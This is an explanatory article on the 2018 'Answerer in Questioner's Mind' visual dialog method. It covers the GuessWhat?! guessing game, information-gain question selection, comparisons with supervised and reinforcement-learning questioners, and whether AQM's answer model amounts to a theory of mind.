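# Answerer in Questioner's Mind: the 2018 visual dialog method of Lee, Heo and Zhang

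## The guessing game and why machines asked poor questions

"Answerer in Questioner's Mind" (AQM) is a method for choosing questions that help a machine find out what its partner has in mind. The machine keeps a statistical model of the partner, uses it to predict how the partner would answer each available question, and asks the question whose answer should be most informative. Lee, Heo and Zhang (2018) presented the method in a paper of the same name at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and tested it mainly on a game of finding an object in a photograph.

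Sang-Woo Lee, the first author, did the work at Seoul National University and had joined Clova AI Research, part of the South Korean internet company Naver, by the time of publication. Yu-Jung Heo and the senior author, Byoung-Tak Zhang, were also at the university, where Zhang heads the Biointelligence Laboratory. The university lists "Learning By Asking" as one of the laboratory's research areas, which means generating questions that reduce a machine's uncertainty about its surroundings.

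Zhang's interest in the subject goes back to the early 1990s. In *Information-Theoretic Objective Functions for Lifelong Learning* (2013), which Lee and colleagues cite, Zhang distinguished passive learners, which take whatever data arrive, from active learners, which choose their data, and asked what quantity an active learner should try to maximize. Some of the candidates in that survey score an action only by what the learner finds out from it, without any outside reward. A player in a guessing game is an active learner, since every question is a choice of what to observe next.

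### The rules and the data

de Vries, Pietquin and colleagues (2016), in *GuessWhat?!*, devised the game as a joint test of vision and dialogue. Two players look at the same photograph. One of them, the answerer (the "oracle" in their paper), receives a random object in it, the target. The other, the questioner, has to identify that object by asking questions, to which the answerer may reply only yes, no or n/a. The third reply covers questions that do not apply or that the picture cannot settle, such as whether a person wears glasses when the face is out of view. The questioner sees the whole picture but has no list of the objects in it. That list appears only when the questioner stops asking and is ready to guess, and the game counts as a success if the questioner then picks the target.

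The photographs come from MS COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined the objects. De Vries and colleagues kept pictures with three to twenty objects and paid more than 10,000 people to play through the online job market Amazon Mechanical Turk. The resulting dataset has 66,537 images and 155,280 games. The introduction of the GuessWhat?! paper gives the number of question-answer pairs as 831,889, and Lee and colleagues repeat this figure. The GuessWhat?! paper's table of statistics gives 821,889, which is very probably right, because *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems* (Strub, de Vries and colleagues, 2017) reports 821,955 for practically the same data.

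People asked an average of 5.2 questions per game and won 84.6% of all games. Another 7.0% ended without a guess because a player disconnected or ran out of time, so people won about 91% of the games they finished. Strub and colleagues, and later Lee and colleagues, compare their models with a human score of 84.4%, which seems to count abandoned games as losses.

De Vries and colleagues note that the ideal strategy is a binary search, in which each question eliminates half of the remaining objects. Human players fell between that and naming objects one by one. They could not see the list of objects, some preferred to enumerate, and some probably used a last question to confirm what they already believed.

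Entropy puts a number on how far a questioner still has to go. If the questioner gives each possible target *c* a probability *p(c)*, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

measured in nats when the logarithm is the natural one. Four equally likely objects carry ln 4, about 1.386 nats. A yes/no question that divides them two and two leaves ln 2, about 0.693, whatever the reply, and a second such question leaves zero. Uneven beliefs carry less: with one object at 70% and three at 10% each, the entropy is about 0.94 nats. A typical GuessWhat?! picture has around eight objects, or ln 8, so three perfect halvings would do. Asking again what the answerer has already answered leaves the entropy where it was, provided that the answerer is consistent.

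### The first machine questioners

De Vries and colleagues divided the questioner's job between two neural networks. The first writes each question from features of the photograph and the dialogue so far. It is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before. The second makes the guess by comparing the finished dialogue with the category and position of every object on the list and giving each object a probability. A third network acts as the answerer. Its best version receives only the question and the target's category and position, and its replies differ from the human ones 21.5% of the time.

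The training was supervised learning, in which a system learns to reproduce recorded human examples. At each point in a recorded game, training adjusted the question network's weights to make the human player's next question more probable. To test the network, de Vries and colleagues had the machines play full games of five questions and replies followed by a guess. The guess was right 46.8% of the time, compared with 17.1% for a random pick.

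Poor questions account for only part of that shortfall. Given dialogues between humans, the guessing network found the target in 61.3% of games, so it would have lost often even with good questions. Weaker questions and the machine answerer's mistakes together caused the further drop of 14.5 points to 46.8%. AQM replaces both the guessing network and the question network, so its margin over this baseline does not measure the quality of its questions alone.

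The questions were still poor. Lee and colleagues reprint a game in which the supervised questioner asked "Is it the cat?" twice, then "Is it the chair?", then "Is it the book?" twice. A human player given the same picture asked whether the target was an animal, a device, and silver. Strub and colleagues show a game in which a supervised questioner asked "Is it a ball?" four times in a row, received a no each time, and lost. These games were selected as examples, so they do not show how often this happened, but Strub and colleagues report that their supervised questioner kept repeating itself, especially on unfamiliar pictures.

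The training objective explains much of this. It rewards the network for questions that people are likely to ask and does not take into account whether they help find the target. A stock question stays likely at almost any point in a game, even just after somebody has asked it. Both teams also made the problem worse by generating sentences with beam search, which looks for the most probable wording. In Strub and colleagues' tests, it used only 512 different words. Drawing words at random according to the network's probabilities raised the vocabulary to 2,893 words but lowered the success rate.

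Strub and colleagues changed the objective. They started from the supervised network and continued with reinforcement learning, which rewards success instead of imitation:

1. The program picks a picture and a target, and the question network produces a question word by word, from a vocabulary of nearly 5,000 words.
2. The machine answerer replies, and the two continue until the question network emits a stop signal or has asked eight questions.
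3. The guessing network picks an object. The whole dialogue earns a reward of 1 if the pick is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The program adjusts the question network so that the word choices in rewarded dialogues become more probable. The answering and guessing networks stay as they were.

The supervised start is necessary because random strings of words would almost never earn a reward. After training, the questioner won 52.3% of games on new pictures, which is 62.0% of the human score of 84.4%. The best version of their own supervised questioner won 44.7%. The new questioner stopped after 4.1 questions on average, although the reward included no penalty for long dialogues. In the game where the supervised questioner had got stuck on the ball, the new one asked about a glove and an umbrella, then about positions, and found a red chair.

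Strub and colleagues also noticed that the trained questioner favored questions about object categories and absolute positions, which the machine answerer answers most reliably. The answerer received only the target's category and position, so it had no information about color or shape beyond what the category implied. Reinforcement learning had therefore fitted the questions to this answerer's limits, whereas a human partner could also answer questions about color.

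All of these scores come from small networks of 2016 and 2017 and do not show what current systems can do. But Cai, Han and Wang (2025) still complained that existing methods for this kind of dialogue lacked a clear strategy for generating questions.

### A winning rule that ignores the picture

In August 2017, a year before AQM, the Seoul laboratory showed that a high score at GuessWhat?! could mean little. Han, Lee and four colleagues, a group that included all three AQM authors, beat every earlier machine at the game with a fixed rule and no learning. They reported the result in a workshop paper, *Criteria for Human-Compatible AI in Two-Player Vision-Language Tasks*.

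Two vertical lines divide the image into equal thirds. One reply means the left third, another means the right, and n/a means the middle. The answerer gives the reply for the third that contains the center of the target. The next question divides that third into three with horizontal lines, the one after it uses vertical lines again, and so on. Five replies identify one of 243 small regions, and the questioner never has to know what the image shows.

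| Questions asked | Targets found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38.96% |
| 2 | 56.25% |
| 3 | 76.61% |
| 4 | 85.85% |
| 5 | 94.34% |

The program beat the reinforcement-learning questioner with two questions, the human score of 84.4% with four, and the human score for finished games, 90.8%, with five. Because targets cluster near the middle of photographs, Han and colleagues also tried moving the first two lines inward, to 41% and 59% of the width, which raised the two-question result to 59.40%. When they gave the program the outlines of the listed objects, which the game reveals only at the end, it found 87.67% of targets with two questions. This is roughly the expected result, since two questions with three possible replies each can distinguish nine objects, and a typical picture has eight.

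The rule is effective largely because of how it uses the answer "n/a". In human games, only 2.2% of answers are "n/a", so in practice a person's answer distinguishes two cases. The rule makes "n/a" a third meaningful answer, used about as often as "yes" and "no". The game allows this, and Han and colleagues point out that people ask about location too. But the two machines had agreed on a private code before the game began. Someone who didn't know the code would answer the questions in their ordinary sense, and the search would go wrong from the first question.

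Han and colleagues concluded from this that accuracy between two machines is a poor measure of whether a system can communicate with people. They used self-play, in which a machine questioner plays with a machine answerer, and this tests only whether the two machines work well together. Lee and colleagues later gave a more extreme example. An answerer that says "no" when the answer is "yes" may score just as well in self-play, because the questioner can learn to reverse the replies, but the pair's score would fall close to zero if a human replaced either machine.

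Han and colleagues kept accuracy as the goal and added a condition. Write *f(O, Q)* for the accuracy of answerer *O* playing with questioner *Q*, and *O*ₕ for a human answerer. A questioner *Q* is compatible with the human answerer if

f(Oₕ, Q) > (1 − t) · max f(Oₕ, Q′),

where the maximum runs over all possible questioners *Q′* and *t* is a small positive threshold. Suppose that the best conceivable questioner would win 90% of its games with people and that *t* is 0.1. A compatible questioner must then win more than 81%. They define a compatible answerer in the same way, by its games with a human questioner, and ask for the most accurate pair in which both machines pass.

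The definition specifies what to measure, but it takes a lot of work to apply because every candidate has to play with people. It also leaves *t* open, and nobody knows the maximum. Han and colleagues ran no games with people themselves. They observed that researchers usually take the shortcut of fitting the answerer to recorded human questions, then fitting the questioner to that machine answerer. The second step does not guarantee that the questioner will work with people. As an easier substitute for human trials, they suggested measuring how closely a system's behavior resembles a person's, preferably with another network trained to tell the two apart. This assumes that a questioner that sounds human will also work well with humans, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The condition may also be easier to meet than it appears. Han and colleagues concede that their own questioner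 could explain its code before the game starts, and a patient person who followed the instructions might well help it pass the threshold.

### Predicting the partner

The reinforcement-learning questioner and the rule of thirds both did well because their questions suited a particular answerer, but neither contained an explicit model of that answerer. The reinforcement-learning questioner's fit was implicit in its network's weights, while programmers had arranged the rule of thirds to fit beforehand. Lee and colleagues took the idea of using an explicit model from theory of mind, psychology's term for the ability to attribute mental states to others and predict their behavior from them.

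The term comes from David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have such an ability. They showed a chimpanzee films of a person struggling with a problem, such as food out of reach, and then offered it photographs, one of which showed the solution. It mostly chose that one, which they took as a sign that it understood what the person wanted. They called the ability a "theory" because one cannot observe mental states directly but has to infer them, and can use these inferences to predict what others will do.

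Lee and colleagues use the idea in a narrower form, in which the questioner predicts only the answerer's reply. It estimates how likely a yes, a no or an n/a would be if the target were the cat, then does the same for the chair and the book. It can use these probabilities to compare questions before asking any of them.

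## How the questioner chooses a question and makes its guess

Before a game begins, AQM needs a list of possible targets with a starting probability for each, a set of candidate questions, and an answer model, which predicts the answerer's replies. For GuessWhat?!, Lee and colleagues used a small neural network as the answer model. It takes in the photograph, a crop of one object, that object's position and category, and the question, and outputs probabilities for yes, no and n/a. In the main experiments, the candidates were 200 questions from recorded human games.

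The list of possible targets was harder to obtain, because the questioner isn't allowed to see the list of objects until it makes its guess. Lee and colleagues ran each photograph through YOLO9000, a ready-made program that detects and labels objects. If it finds *N* objects, each starts with a 1/*N* probability of being the target. An object that the detector misses doesn't affect which questions AQM asks.

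### One turn of the game

Each turn then runs as follows:

1. The questioner computes the information gain of every candidate question, meaning the expected fall in its uncertainty about the target from hearing the answer.
2. It asks the question with the highest gain.
3. It uses the reply to update the probability of every object by Bayes' rule.
4. It starts the next turn from the updated probabilities. After a fixed number of questions, it guesses the most probable object.

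The information gain of a question *q* is

I(q) = Σ p(c | h) · p̃(a | c, q) · ln [ p̃(a | c, q) / p̃(a | q) ],

where the sum runs over every possible target *c* and every possible answer *a*. The history *h* is the list of questions and answers so far, and p(c | h) is the posterior, the questioner's current probability for target *c*. The answer model supplies p̃(a | c, q), the probability of answer *a* if the target is *c*. The tilde marks it as an estimate, since the questioner cannot look inside the answerer. The last term, p̃(a | q), is the probability of hearing *a* when the target is unknown. It is the average of the answer model's predictions over all targets, weighted by the posterior:

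p̃(a | q) = Σ p(c | h) · p̃(a | c, q), summed over *c*.

The information gain also equals the questioner's current uncertainty about the reply, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew the target. A good question therefore has an answer that is hard to predict without knowing the target but easy to predict once the target is known. If the answerer replies by tossing a coin, the gain is zero, because knowing the target doesn't make the answer any easier to predict.

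After the reply, the update is

p(c | h, q, a) = p(c | h) · p̃(a | c, q) / p̃(a | q).

Objects for which the answer model gave the answerer's reply a high probability become more likely, and the others become less likely. The posterior at the end of the game ranks the objects, so the questioner needs no separate guessing network.

As Lee and colleagues point out, others had already used information gain to choose questions. Joseph Polifroni and Marilyn Walker used it to build a decision tree of questions for recommending restaurants, and Anselm Rothe and colleagues used it to generate questions in the game Battleship. Unlike these earlier methods, AQM takes its predictions from a trained network, so it needs no hand-written rules, and it builds a new tree for every photograph.

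### A worked example

Suppose the detector finds a person, a dog, a cup and a chair, and the answerer answers correctly 90% of the time, whatever the question. Each object starts with a 0.25 probability of being the target.

"Is it alive?" should get a yes with probability 0.9 for the person and the dog, and 0.1 for the cup and the chair. Yes and no are equally likely overall, so the uncertainty about the reply is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If the questioner knew the target, 0.325 nats of uncertainty would still remain, because one reply in ten is wrong. The information gain is the difference, 0.368 nats.

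"Is it a cup?" should get a yes 30% of the time, mostly when the target is the cup and sometimes by mistake. The uncertainty about the reply is 0.611 nats. Subtracting the same 0.325 leaves a gain of 0.286, so the questioner asks "Is it alive?" instead.

If the answerer says yes, the person and the dog rise to 0.45 each and the other two fall to 0.05 each. The next question is "Is it a person?", with a gain of 0.365 nats, and suppose that the answer is again yes:

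| Object | Start | After "alive": yes | After "person": yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Dog | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Cup | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Chair | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

No object's probability ever drops to zero, so later answers can correct a mistake. If the second answer had been no, the dog would have been the most likely object, with a probability of 0.75.

The example also shows that the method can overvalue repeated questions. For GuessWhat?!, Lee and colleagues assumed that a reply depends only on the target and the current question, not on the answerer's earlier replies. The formula therefore treats a second "Is it alive?" as a new check with an independent 10% chance of error. It gives the repeat 0.146 nats, more than the 0.080 it now gives to "Is it a cup?" But the machine answerer always gives its most probable answer, so it would repeat its first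 reply. The questioner would learn nothing, yet the update would count that reply twice. The algorithm has no rule against repeats. In a game printed in *Learning Goal-Oriented Visual Dialog Agents* (Chang and Peng, 2019), a questioner built on the same formula asked "Boy on left?" six times in ten questions and lost.

### Ten thousand images of digits

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on MNIST Counting Dialog, a toy task they created, in which they could control how often the answerer made mistakes. Each image contains 16 small digits, and each digit has a color, a background color, a value from 0 to 9 and one of two drawing styles. The questioner has to find one image among 10,000 by asking how many digits have a given property, such as being red. There are 22 possible questions, one for each property.

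This task uses no neural networks. The answer model is a table, compiled from 30,000 training images, that records how often the answerer reported each number for each true number.

Identifying one of 10,000 equally likely images takes ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, of information, so a questioner with six questions needs an average of about 1.5 nats from each. A yes/no question can supply at most 0.69 nats, but a counting question can supply more. When the answerer read every property correctly, AQM found the target within six questions almost every time. Its success rate fell to 51% when the answerer read properties with 95% accuracy on average, and to 39% at 90% accuracy.

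The fall is steep because each answer combines 16 readings, and at 95% accuracy at least one of the 16 is wrong more than half the time, though not every misreading changes the count in question. Ranking questions by information gain takes these errors into account. Lee and colleagues describe a small set of images in which the number of 1s and the number of 6s would each identify the target if the answerer never erred. If the answerer can err, the question about 1s is better, because the images differ more in their number of 1s and a slight miscount is less likely to point to the wrong image. A question about 0s is useless in both cases, since every image in the set has exactly one 0.

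### How much the choice of question contributed

GuessWhat?! is a harder test, with real photographs and human wording. These are the main scores, all from small networks of 2018 or earlier. In rows marked "human answers", the answer model learned from recorded human replies. In rows marked "machine answers", it learned from the replies of the same machine answerer used in the test.

| Questioner | Questions | Targets found |
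|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | 5 | 46.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.1 on average | 52.3% |
| Random questions, AQM's guesser (human answers) | 5 | 42.48% |
| AQM (human answers) | 5 | 65.66% |
| Random questions, AQM's guesser (machine answers) | 5 | 46.36% |
| Best version of AQM (machine answers) | 5 | 72.89% |
| Best version of AQM (machine answers) | 10 | 78.72% |

Asking the question with the highest information gain, instead of a random one, raised the rate of correct guesses from 42.48% to 65.66%. This is the cleanest comparison of the effect of question choice because the two questioners were otherwise the same. Both drew on randomly sampled human questions, used the same answer model and made the guess in the same way.

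The comparison with the supervised questioner of de Vries and colleagues is much harder to interpret. Random questions with AQM's guesser scored 46.36%, almost the same as the 46.8% of the supervised network, which had learned to write questions for each picture. Unless that network's questions were no better than random ones, AQM had the better guesser, and part of its lead comes from that. These figures don't show how large that part is. Giving the supervised network's questions to AQM's guesser would measure it, but Lee and colleagues did not report such an experiment. The guesser also benefited from practice with its partner, since the random questioner scored four points less when its answer model had learned only from people.

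The best version of AQM found 49.79% of targets after two questions, 63.63% after three and 72.89% after five. Another five questions added only about six points. Lee and colleagues describe the result after ten questions as near-human, comparing it with the 84.4% that Strub and colleagues give for people. It is 12 points below the roughly 91% that people achieve in the games they finish, and people needed only about five questions on average. The people also played with other people, while AQM played with a machine whose replies it had learned from.

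### The objection about detected objects

In a review published by NeurIPS, the third anonymous reviewer of Lee and colleagues' paper noted that AQM starts with a list of detected objects, while the systems it is compared with have to identify what is in the picture. The reviewer suggested adding a comparison system that receives the same detections, but the published paper does not include one.

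The objection is fair for the rival methods. Their question networks were at a disadvantage because they received only a numerical summary of the whole photograph, with no separate entry for each object. Their guessing networks did get the true list of objects at the end of the game, as the rules allow. The objection does not affect the 23-point difference between AQM and the random questioner, because both had the same detections.

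Nobody knows how much of AQM's lead over its rivals would remain in a fair test. Information about objects may matter a great deal in this game. Chang and Peng gave a questioner much like AQM the true list of objects from the start, and it scored 78.58% after five questions, compared with AQM's 72.89%. They attribute the gap to the detector's errors, but their version differed in a few other ways, such as which questions it could choose from, so the list may not explain the whole gap.

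The table in the paper also leaves out a stronger system, so AQM's "large margin" was over the first generation of these systems. Zhao and Tresp (2018) posted an improved reinforcement-learning system in July, five months before the conference, in *Learning Goal-Oriented Visual Dialog via Tempered Policy Gradient*. During training, the system drew words from a flattened probability distribution so that it tried unusual words more often. Zhao and Tresp also rebuilt the guessing network to look up the relevant question-answer pairs, and trained it with rewards along with the question network. Chang and Peng list the system's score as 74.31%, slightly above AQM's after five questions.

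### Whether reinforcement learning has the same objective

Lee and colleagues also make a theoretical claim about their rivals. In an appendix, they argue that reinforcement learning and AQM pursue the same objective, and that a questioner trained by rewards is implicitly learning how its answerer replies. Their derivation takes four steps:

1. Assume that a questioner trained by rewards tries to make the target *c* as probable as possible by the end of the game. It maximizes ln p(c | all questions and answers).
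2. Replace the end of the game by the end of the current turn. The questioner now maximizes ln p(c | h, q, a).
3. Apply Bayes' rule. The expression becomes ln p(c | h) + ln [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]. The first term is the same for every question and drops out.
4. The questioner knows neither the target nor the coming answer, so average the second term over both, using the current probabilities. The result is exactly the information gain I(q).

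The algebra in the third and fourth steps is sound. The second step is an assumption, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, and it restricts the result to one question ahead. AQM therefore cannot learn to ask a question that helps only in combination with a later one, which reinforcement learning can in principle do because it rewards the whole dialogue.

A small example shows how this can make AQM win fewer games. A picture contains three identical brown wooden chairs, a brown dog, a white wooden table and a white cup. The answerer makes no mistakes, and the questioner has two turns and three candidate questions: "Is it a chair?", "Is it brown?" and "Is it wooden?" AQM begins with the chair question, which divides the objects three and three and gains 0.693 nats. Each of the others divides them four and two and gains 0.637. But after a yes, neither remaining question can separate the chairs,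 and after a no, one question is not enough to separate the other three objects. AQM wins half of its games. A questioner that asked about brown and then about wooden would win two thirds, because it would identify the dog, the table or the cup with certainty and guess only among the chairs.

Lee and colleagues propose a remedy, "multi-step AQM", which would maximize the information from several coming answers together. The computation required grows quickly with the number of turns. With 200 candidate questions and three possible answers, looking just two turns ahead means considering 120,000 combinations of a question, an answer and a second question. They suggest searching only the promising branches with Monte Carlo tree search, which is used in programs that play Go, but report no test of it. Short-sightedness may do little harm in GuessWhat?!, however. Chang and Peng used reinforcement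 learning to improve on a questioner of this kind, and theirs did better only in longer games.

The first step hides another difference, which looking further ahead would not remove. Strub and colleagues rewarded correct guesses, not the logarithm of the target's probability, and the two can favor different questions even on the last turn. Suppose that two people in a picture have a probability of 0.3 each and four other objects 0.1 each, with one question left and no errors. "Is it a person?" gains 0.673 nats, but the questioner must then guess between two people or among four objects, and wins 40% of the time. "Is it the person on the left?" gains 0.611 nats, but the questioner wins 60% of the time, because after a "no" it can guess the other person. AQM would ask the first question, and a questioner trained perfectly on wins would ask the second. In the appendix, Lee and colleagues write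 that the two methods "share the same objective function", but in the main text they more accurately call the objectives similar.

Shukla, Elmadjian and colleagues (2019), in *What Should I Ask?*, tried to combine the two by using information gain as a reward. Their questioner earned the sum of its gains over the dialogue if its final guess was correct. With this reward alone, it found the target in 51.6% of games on new pictures. The figure rose to 57.5% when they also rewarded questions that concentrated the probability on a few objects, and to 58.8% when they stopped rewarding repeated questions. They concluded, contrary to Lee and colleagues, that information gain alone does not make the difference.

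That conclusion is too strong. Shukla and colleagues measured how much the actual reply changed a guessing network's probabilities, whereas AQM predicts the change before asking, using an explicit answer model. Shukla and colleagues also list the scores of Strub and colleagues as accuracies, but these are percentages of the human score. When the scores are converted to accuracies, Strub's questioner found about 48.5% of targets on new pictures when it wrote questions the same way, by always taking the most probable next word. Shukla and colleagues' own figures seem to be plain accuracies. If they are, rewarding information gain alone worked slightly better than rewarding wins alone.

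The first NeurIPS reviewer had also suggested a combination, in which reinforcement learning would train questioners that carry an explicit model of the partner. Cai, Han and Wang (2025), in *Divide-and-Conquer*, do something close to this. During training, an internal answerer, an idea they credit to AQM, answers each question for all *k* objects still in play. If *l* is the larger of the number of yeses and the number of noes, the question earns

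1 − |l − k/2| / (k/2).

In the example with the person, the dog, the cup and the chair, "Is it alive?" would get a reward of 1 and "Is it a cup?" would get 0.5. A question with the same answer for every object would get 0. The questioner still writes its own questions, and it does not need to compute the reward after training.

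## The questioner's model of the answerer, and whether it is a theory of mind

AQM uses its answer model twice in every turn, first to choose the question and then to interpret the reply. An error in the model can therefore lead to a poor question and a wrong conclusion from the answer.

### Learning from people or from the partner

Lee and colleagues compared three kinds of answer model for GuessWhat?!. One learned separately from the machine answerer but used the same recorded human games ("indA" in the paper). Another learned from the machine answerer's own replies to the questions in those games ("depA"). The third was an exact copy of the answerer ("trueA"). In a further test, the training data for the answerer and the answer model came from different human games.

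| Answer model | Questions | Targets found |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers, separate data | 5 | 61.64% |
| Human answers, same data | 5 | 66.73% |
| Answerer's replies, separate data | 5 | 70.90% |
| Answerer's replies, same data | 5 | 72.89% |
| Answerer's replies, same data | 10 | 78.72% |
| Exact copy | 10 | 81.96% |

Learning from the answerer's replies added six points when the questioner and answerer had the same data and nine when they did not. The questioner's model learns from recorded games what a person would say, but the machine answerer disagrees with people about a fifth of the time. The questioner can learn the answerer's mistakes from its replies, and a predictable mistake can be almost as useful as a correct answer. If the answerer always calls a sofa a chair, a questioner that knows this can allow for it.

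The replies also made up for most of the difference in background. Separating the data lowered the score by five points when the answer model had learned only from people, but by only two points when it had learned from the answerer. Part of both losses may come from the answerer, which had fewer games to learn from.

With three questions, the exact copy was hardly better than the model trained on replies (63.76% against 63.63%), and with ten it was about three points better. The learned model was therefore already close to the best available, but it needed a lot of training data. The training portion of GuessWhat?! contains more than half a million questions, and no person would answer that many before starting to play. The scores show that an accurate model of the partner helps, but not whether AQM could learn one quickly.

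### Asking the same thing twice

In GuessWhat?!, AQM overvalues repeated questions because it assumes that each answer is independent of the earlier ones, given the target and the question:

p̃(a | c, q, h) = p̃(a | c, q).

With this assumption, a questioner that has eight objects and 200 candidate questions can compute 1,600 sets of predictions at the start and use them for the whole game. Without it, the questioner would need an answer model that reads the dialogue, and would have to rerun that model after every reply.

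The cost is false confidence. Suppose that there are two equally likely objects, a dog and a cup, and that answers are 90% reliable. After one yes to "Is it the dog?", the dog has a probability of 0.90. After a second yes to the same question, it has

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 0.99.

With a consistent answerer, the correct figure is still 0.90.

The assumption is true of the machine answerer, which, as Chang and Peng point out, never receives the earlier dialogue. But AQM treats the 10% as chance, when it reflects the questioner's ignorance of what the answerer's fixed reply will be. Repetition doesn't reduce that ignorance, though it would help if the errors were random.

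To get this right, the questioner would have to be uncertain about the answerer as well as the target. It would then learn something about the answerer from the first reply and predict that the second would be the same. *Large-Scale Answerer in Questioner's Mind for Visual Dialog Question Generation* (2019), by Lee and other colleagues, presents AQM+, a successor that drops the independence assumption.

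### A student that overtakes its teacher

Chang and Peng looked for a way to keep AQM's good questions while depending less on the answer model. They built an "expert" that chooses questions by AQM's formula but receives the true list of objects, and used it to teach a neural network:

1. The student network plays games with the machine answerer. It receives the photograph and the dialogue so far, but no list of objects, and chooses from 200 questions.
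2. At each of the first four turns, the expert supplies the question it would have asked, and the student learns to choose that one. Recorded human games cover only the situations that people happened to reach, whereas the expert can advise on any situation the student gets into.
3. At the fifth turn, a second expert takes over. It knows the target and picks the question whose answer will raise the target's probability most. This added 4.31 points on the validation games. Using the second expert earlier made the results worse, because an expert that knows the target is an apple may open with "Is it an apple?"
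4. Reinforcement learning then refines the student in games of five to ten questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess.

At the end of a game, the student and the expert both use Bayes' rule and the answer model to make their guess.

| Answer model | Expert, 5 questions | Student, 5 questions | Expert, 10 questions | Student, 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 80.00% | 69.32% | 82.24% | 82.45% |
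| Human answers | 69.77% | 66.95% | 71.43% | 76.31% |

With ten questions, replacing the exact copy with the poorer model lowered the expert's score by 10.81 points and the student's by 6.14. The student trailed in short games. It needed ten questions to overtake an expert with the exact copy, but only six when both used the model trained on human answers.

Chang and Peng conclude that their student is more robust than the expert to errors in the answer model. One reason is that the student uses the model only to guess, while the expert also uses it to choose questions. But the student also had an advantage, because it played against the real machine answerer during reinforcement learning, even in the runs where the answer model had learned only from people. The expert in those runs had no contact with the answerer. Some of the student's robustness therefore probably comes from what it learned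 about the answerer through rewards.

The expert also repeated questions that had already been answered. On the picture where it asked "Boy on left?" six times, a human player needed three questions: whether the target was a person, whether it was leftmost, and whether it was second from the left. The expert asked three different questions, then spent its remaining seven turns repeating two of them and received the same reply every time. The student varied its questions more and won, although it also asked its last question twice.

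In that game the expert used the answer model trained on the answerer's replies, so a poor model is an unlikely cause. Double counting is a better explanation, and may also explain why extra questions helped the expert so little. With the model trained on human answers, the expert gained less than two points between the fifth question and the tenth, while the student gained more than nine.

### Partners who are people

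Lee and colleagues argue that training both machines by reward makes them worse partners for people. The reward depends only on whether the pair succeeds, so it does not rule out a private code such as swapping "yes" and "no". With three possible replies, there are six ways to match words to meanings, and all six can earn the same score. Networks first trained on human games start near the ordinary meanings, but the reward does nothing to keep them there. The argument applies less to Strub and colleagues, who held the answerer fixed and trained only the questioner.

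As evidence, Lee and colleagues cite *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), in which people played GuessWhich, a game of picking out a secret image from a pool. The person asked nine questions, a machine answered in sentences, and the person then clicked on images until they found the right one. One version of the machine had learned only from human dialogues, while the other had then trained further by reinforcement learning in games with a machine questioner.

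Over 560 games, people needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the first version and 7.19 with the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). The players also rated the two versions about equally on six qualities, including accuracy and fluency. Lee and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a deterioration, because the study found no significant difference.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that progress in games between machines does not seem to predict progress with people, but their figures make that less clear. When machines played both roles on the same images, a supervised questioner needed 5.6 guesses with the supervised answerer and 5.3 with the one trained by reward. A questioner trained by reward needed 4.7 with either. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the questioner, and in the human games a person played that role. This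 means the study can't show how a machine questioner trained by reward would do with a human answerer, which is the case that matters for AQM. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest testing that pairing in future work.

Lee and colleagues report no games with human answerers. This is strange, since all three helped write the 2017 workshop paper that defined compatibility by games with people. AQM's best scores come from a questioner that had learned a particular machine's replies, including its mistakes. The answer model trained on human answers would probably suit a human partner better, but nobody knows how well it would do.

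### Whether the answer model is a theory of mind

AQM does a version of both things that define a theory of mind in psychology. It infers a mental state (which object the answerer has in mind) and predicts behavior (the answerer's replies). There is precedent for using the term this way. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) mentions earlier work called "Bayesian theory of mind", which infers what people want by assuming that they act more or less rationally. AQM has much the same structure, but it uses a learned answer model instead of assuming rationality.

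The formula for choosing questions doesn't require the answerer to have a mind. A doctor could use it to choose among 200 laboratory tests when trying to find out which of eight diseases a patient has, given a table of how often each test comes back positive for each disease. The calculation would be the same, and it would not involve a theory of mind.

AQM also cannot represent a false belief. Suppose the target is a toy dog and the answerer takes it for a real one. The answerer will say yes to "Is it alive?" and "Is it an animal?" and no to "Is it a toy?" One mistaken belief explains all three replies, but a questioner that assumes each answer is 90% reliable treats them as three independent errors, with a combined probability of one in a thousand. If the only candidates are this toy and a real dog, equally likely at first, the toy's probability falls to about 0.1%.

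AQM also does not consider what the answerer thinks of the questioner. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) describes such reasoning in levels. An agent at level 0 has a model of its partner's behavior. At level 1, it also considers the partner's beliefs about the agent itself, and higher levels continue this nesting. AQM is at level 0, which may be enough for a guessing game, since Wagner and colleagues note that cooperative tasks often need only shallow reasoning about others, while competitive tasks benefit more from deeper reasoning.

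The most serious limitation is that AQM can't adapt to an individual during a game. The third reviewer of Lee and colleagues' paper suggested testing it with a color-blind answerer, which should make the questioner avoid questions about color. With the right answer model, AQM would do this automatically. Someone who cannot tell red from green would be equally likely to say yes to "Is it red?" for a red cup and for a green one, so if those were the only possible targets, the question's information gain would be zero.

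But AQM would need to have learned that model before the game. With a model of people who see color normally and are 90% reliable, it would calculate an expected information gain of 0.368 nats for the question and, after the reply, give one cup a probability of 0.90, though its actual chance of being right would be 50%. Even surprising replies change only the probabilities of the objects, not the answer model, so AQM would not discover the color blindness however long the game went on. The reviewer asked whether AQM could adapt to a new answerer from a few examples. According to the published paper's appendix, a new answerer requires further training.

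### Machines that adapt to a partner

Rabinowitz and colleagues focused on adaptation. They built ToMnet, a neural network that predicts what simulated agents will do next as they move around a grid. The agents differ in their goals and in how much they can see. To predict what a new agent will do, ToMnet summarizes the agent's character from a few of its earlier episodes and combines this summary with what the agent has done so far in the current episode.

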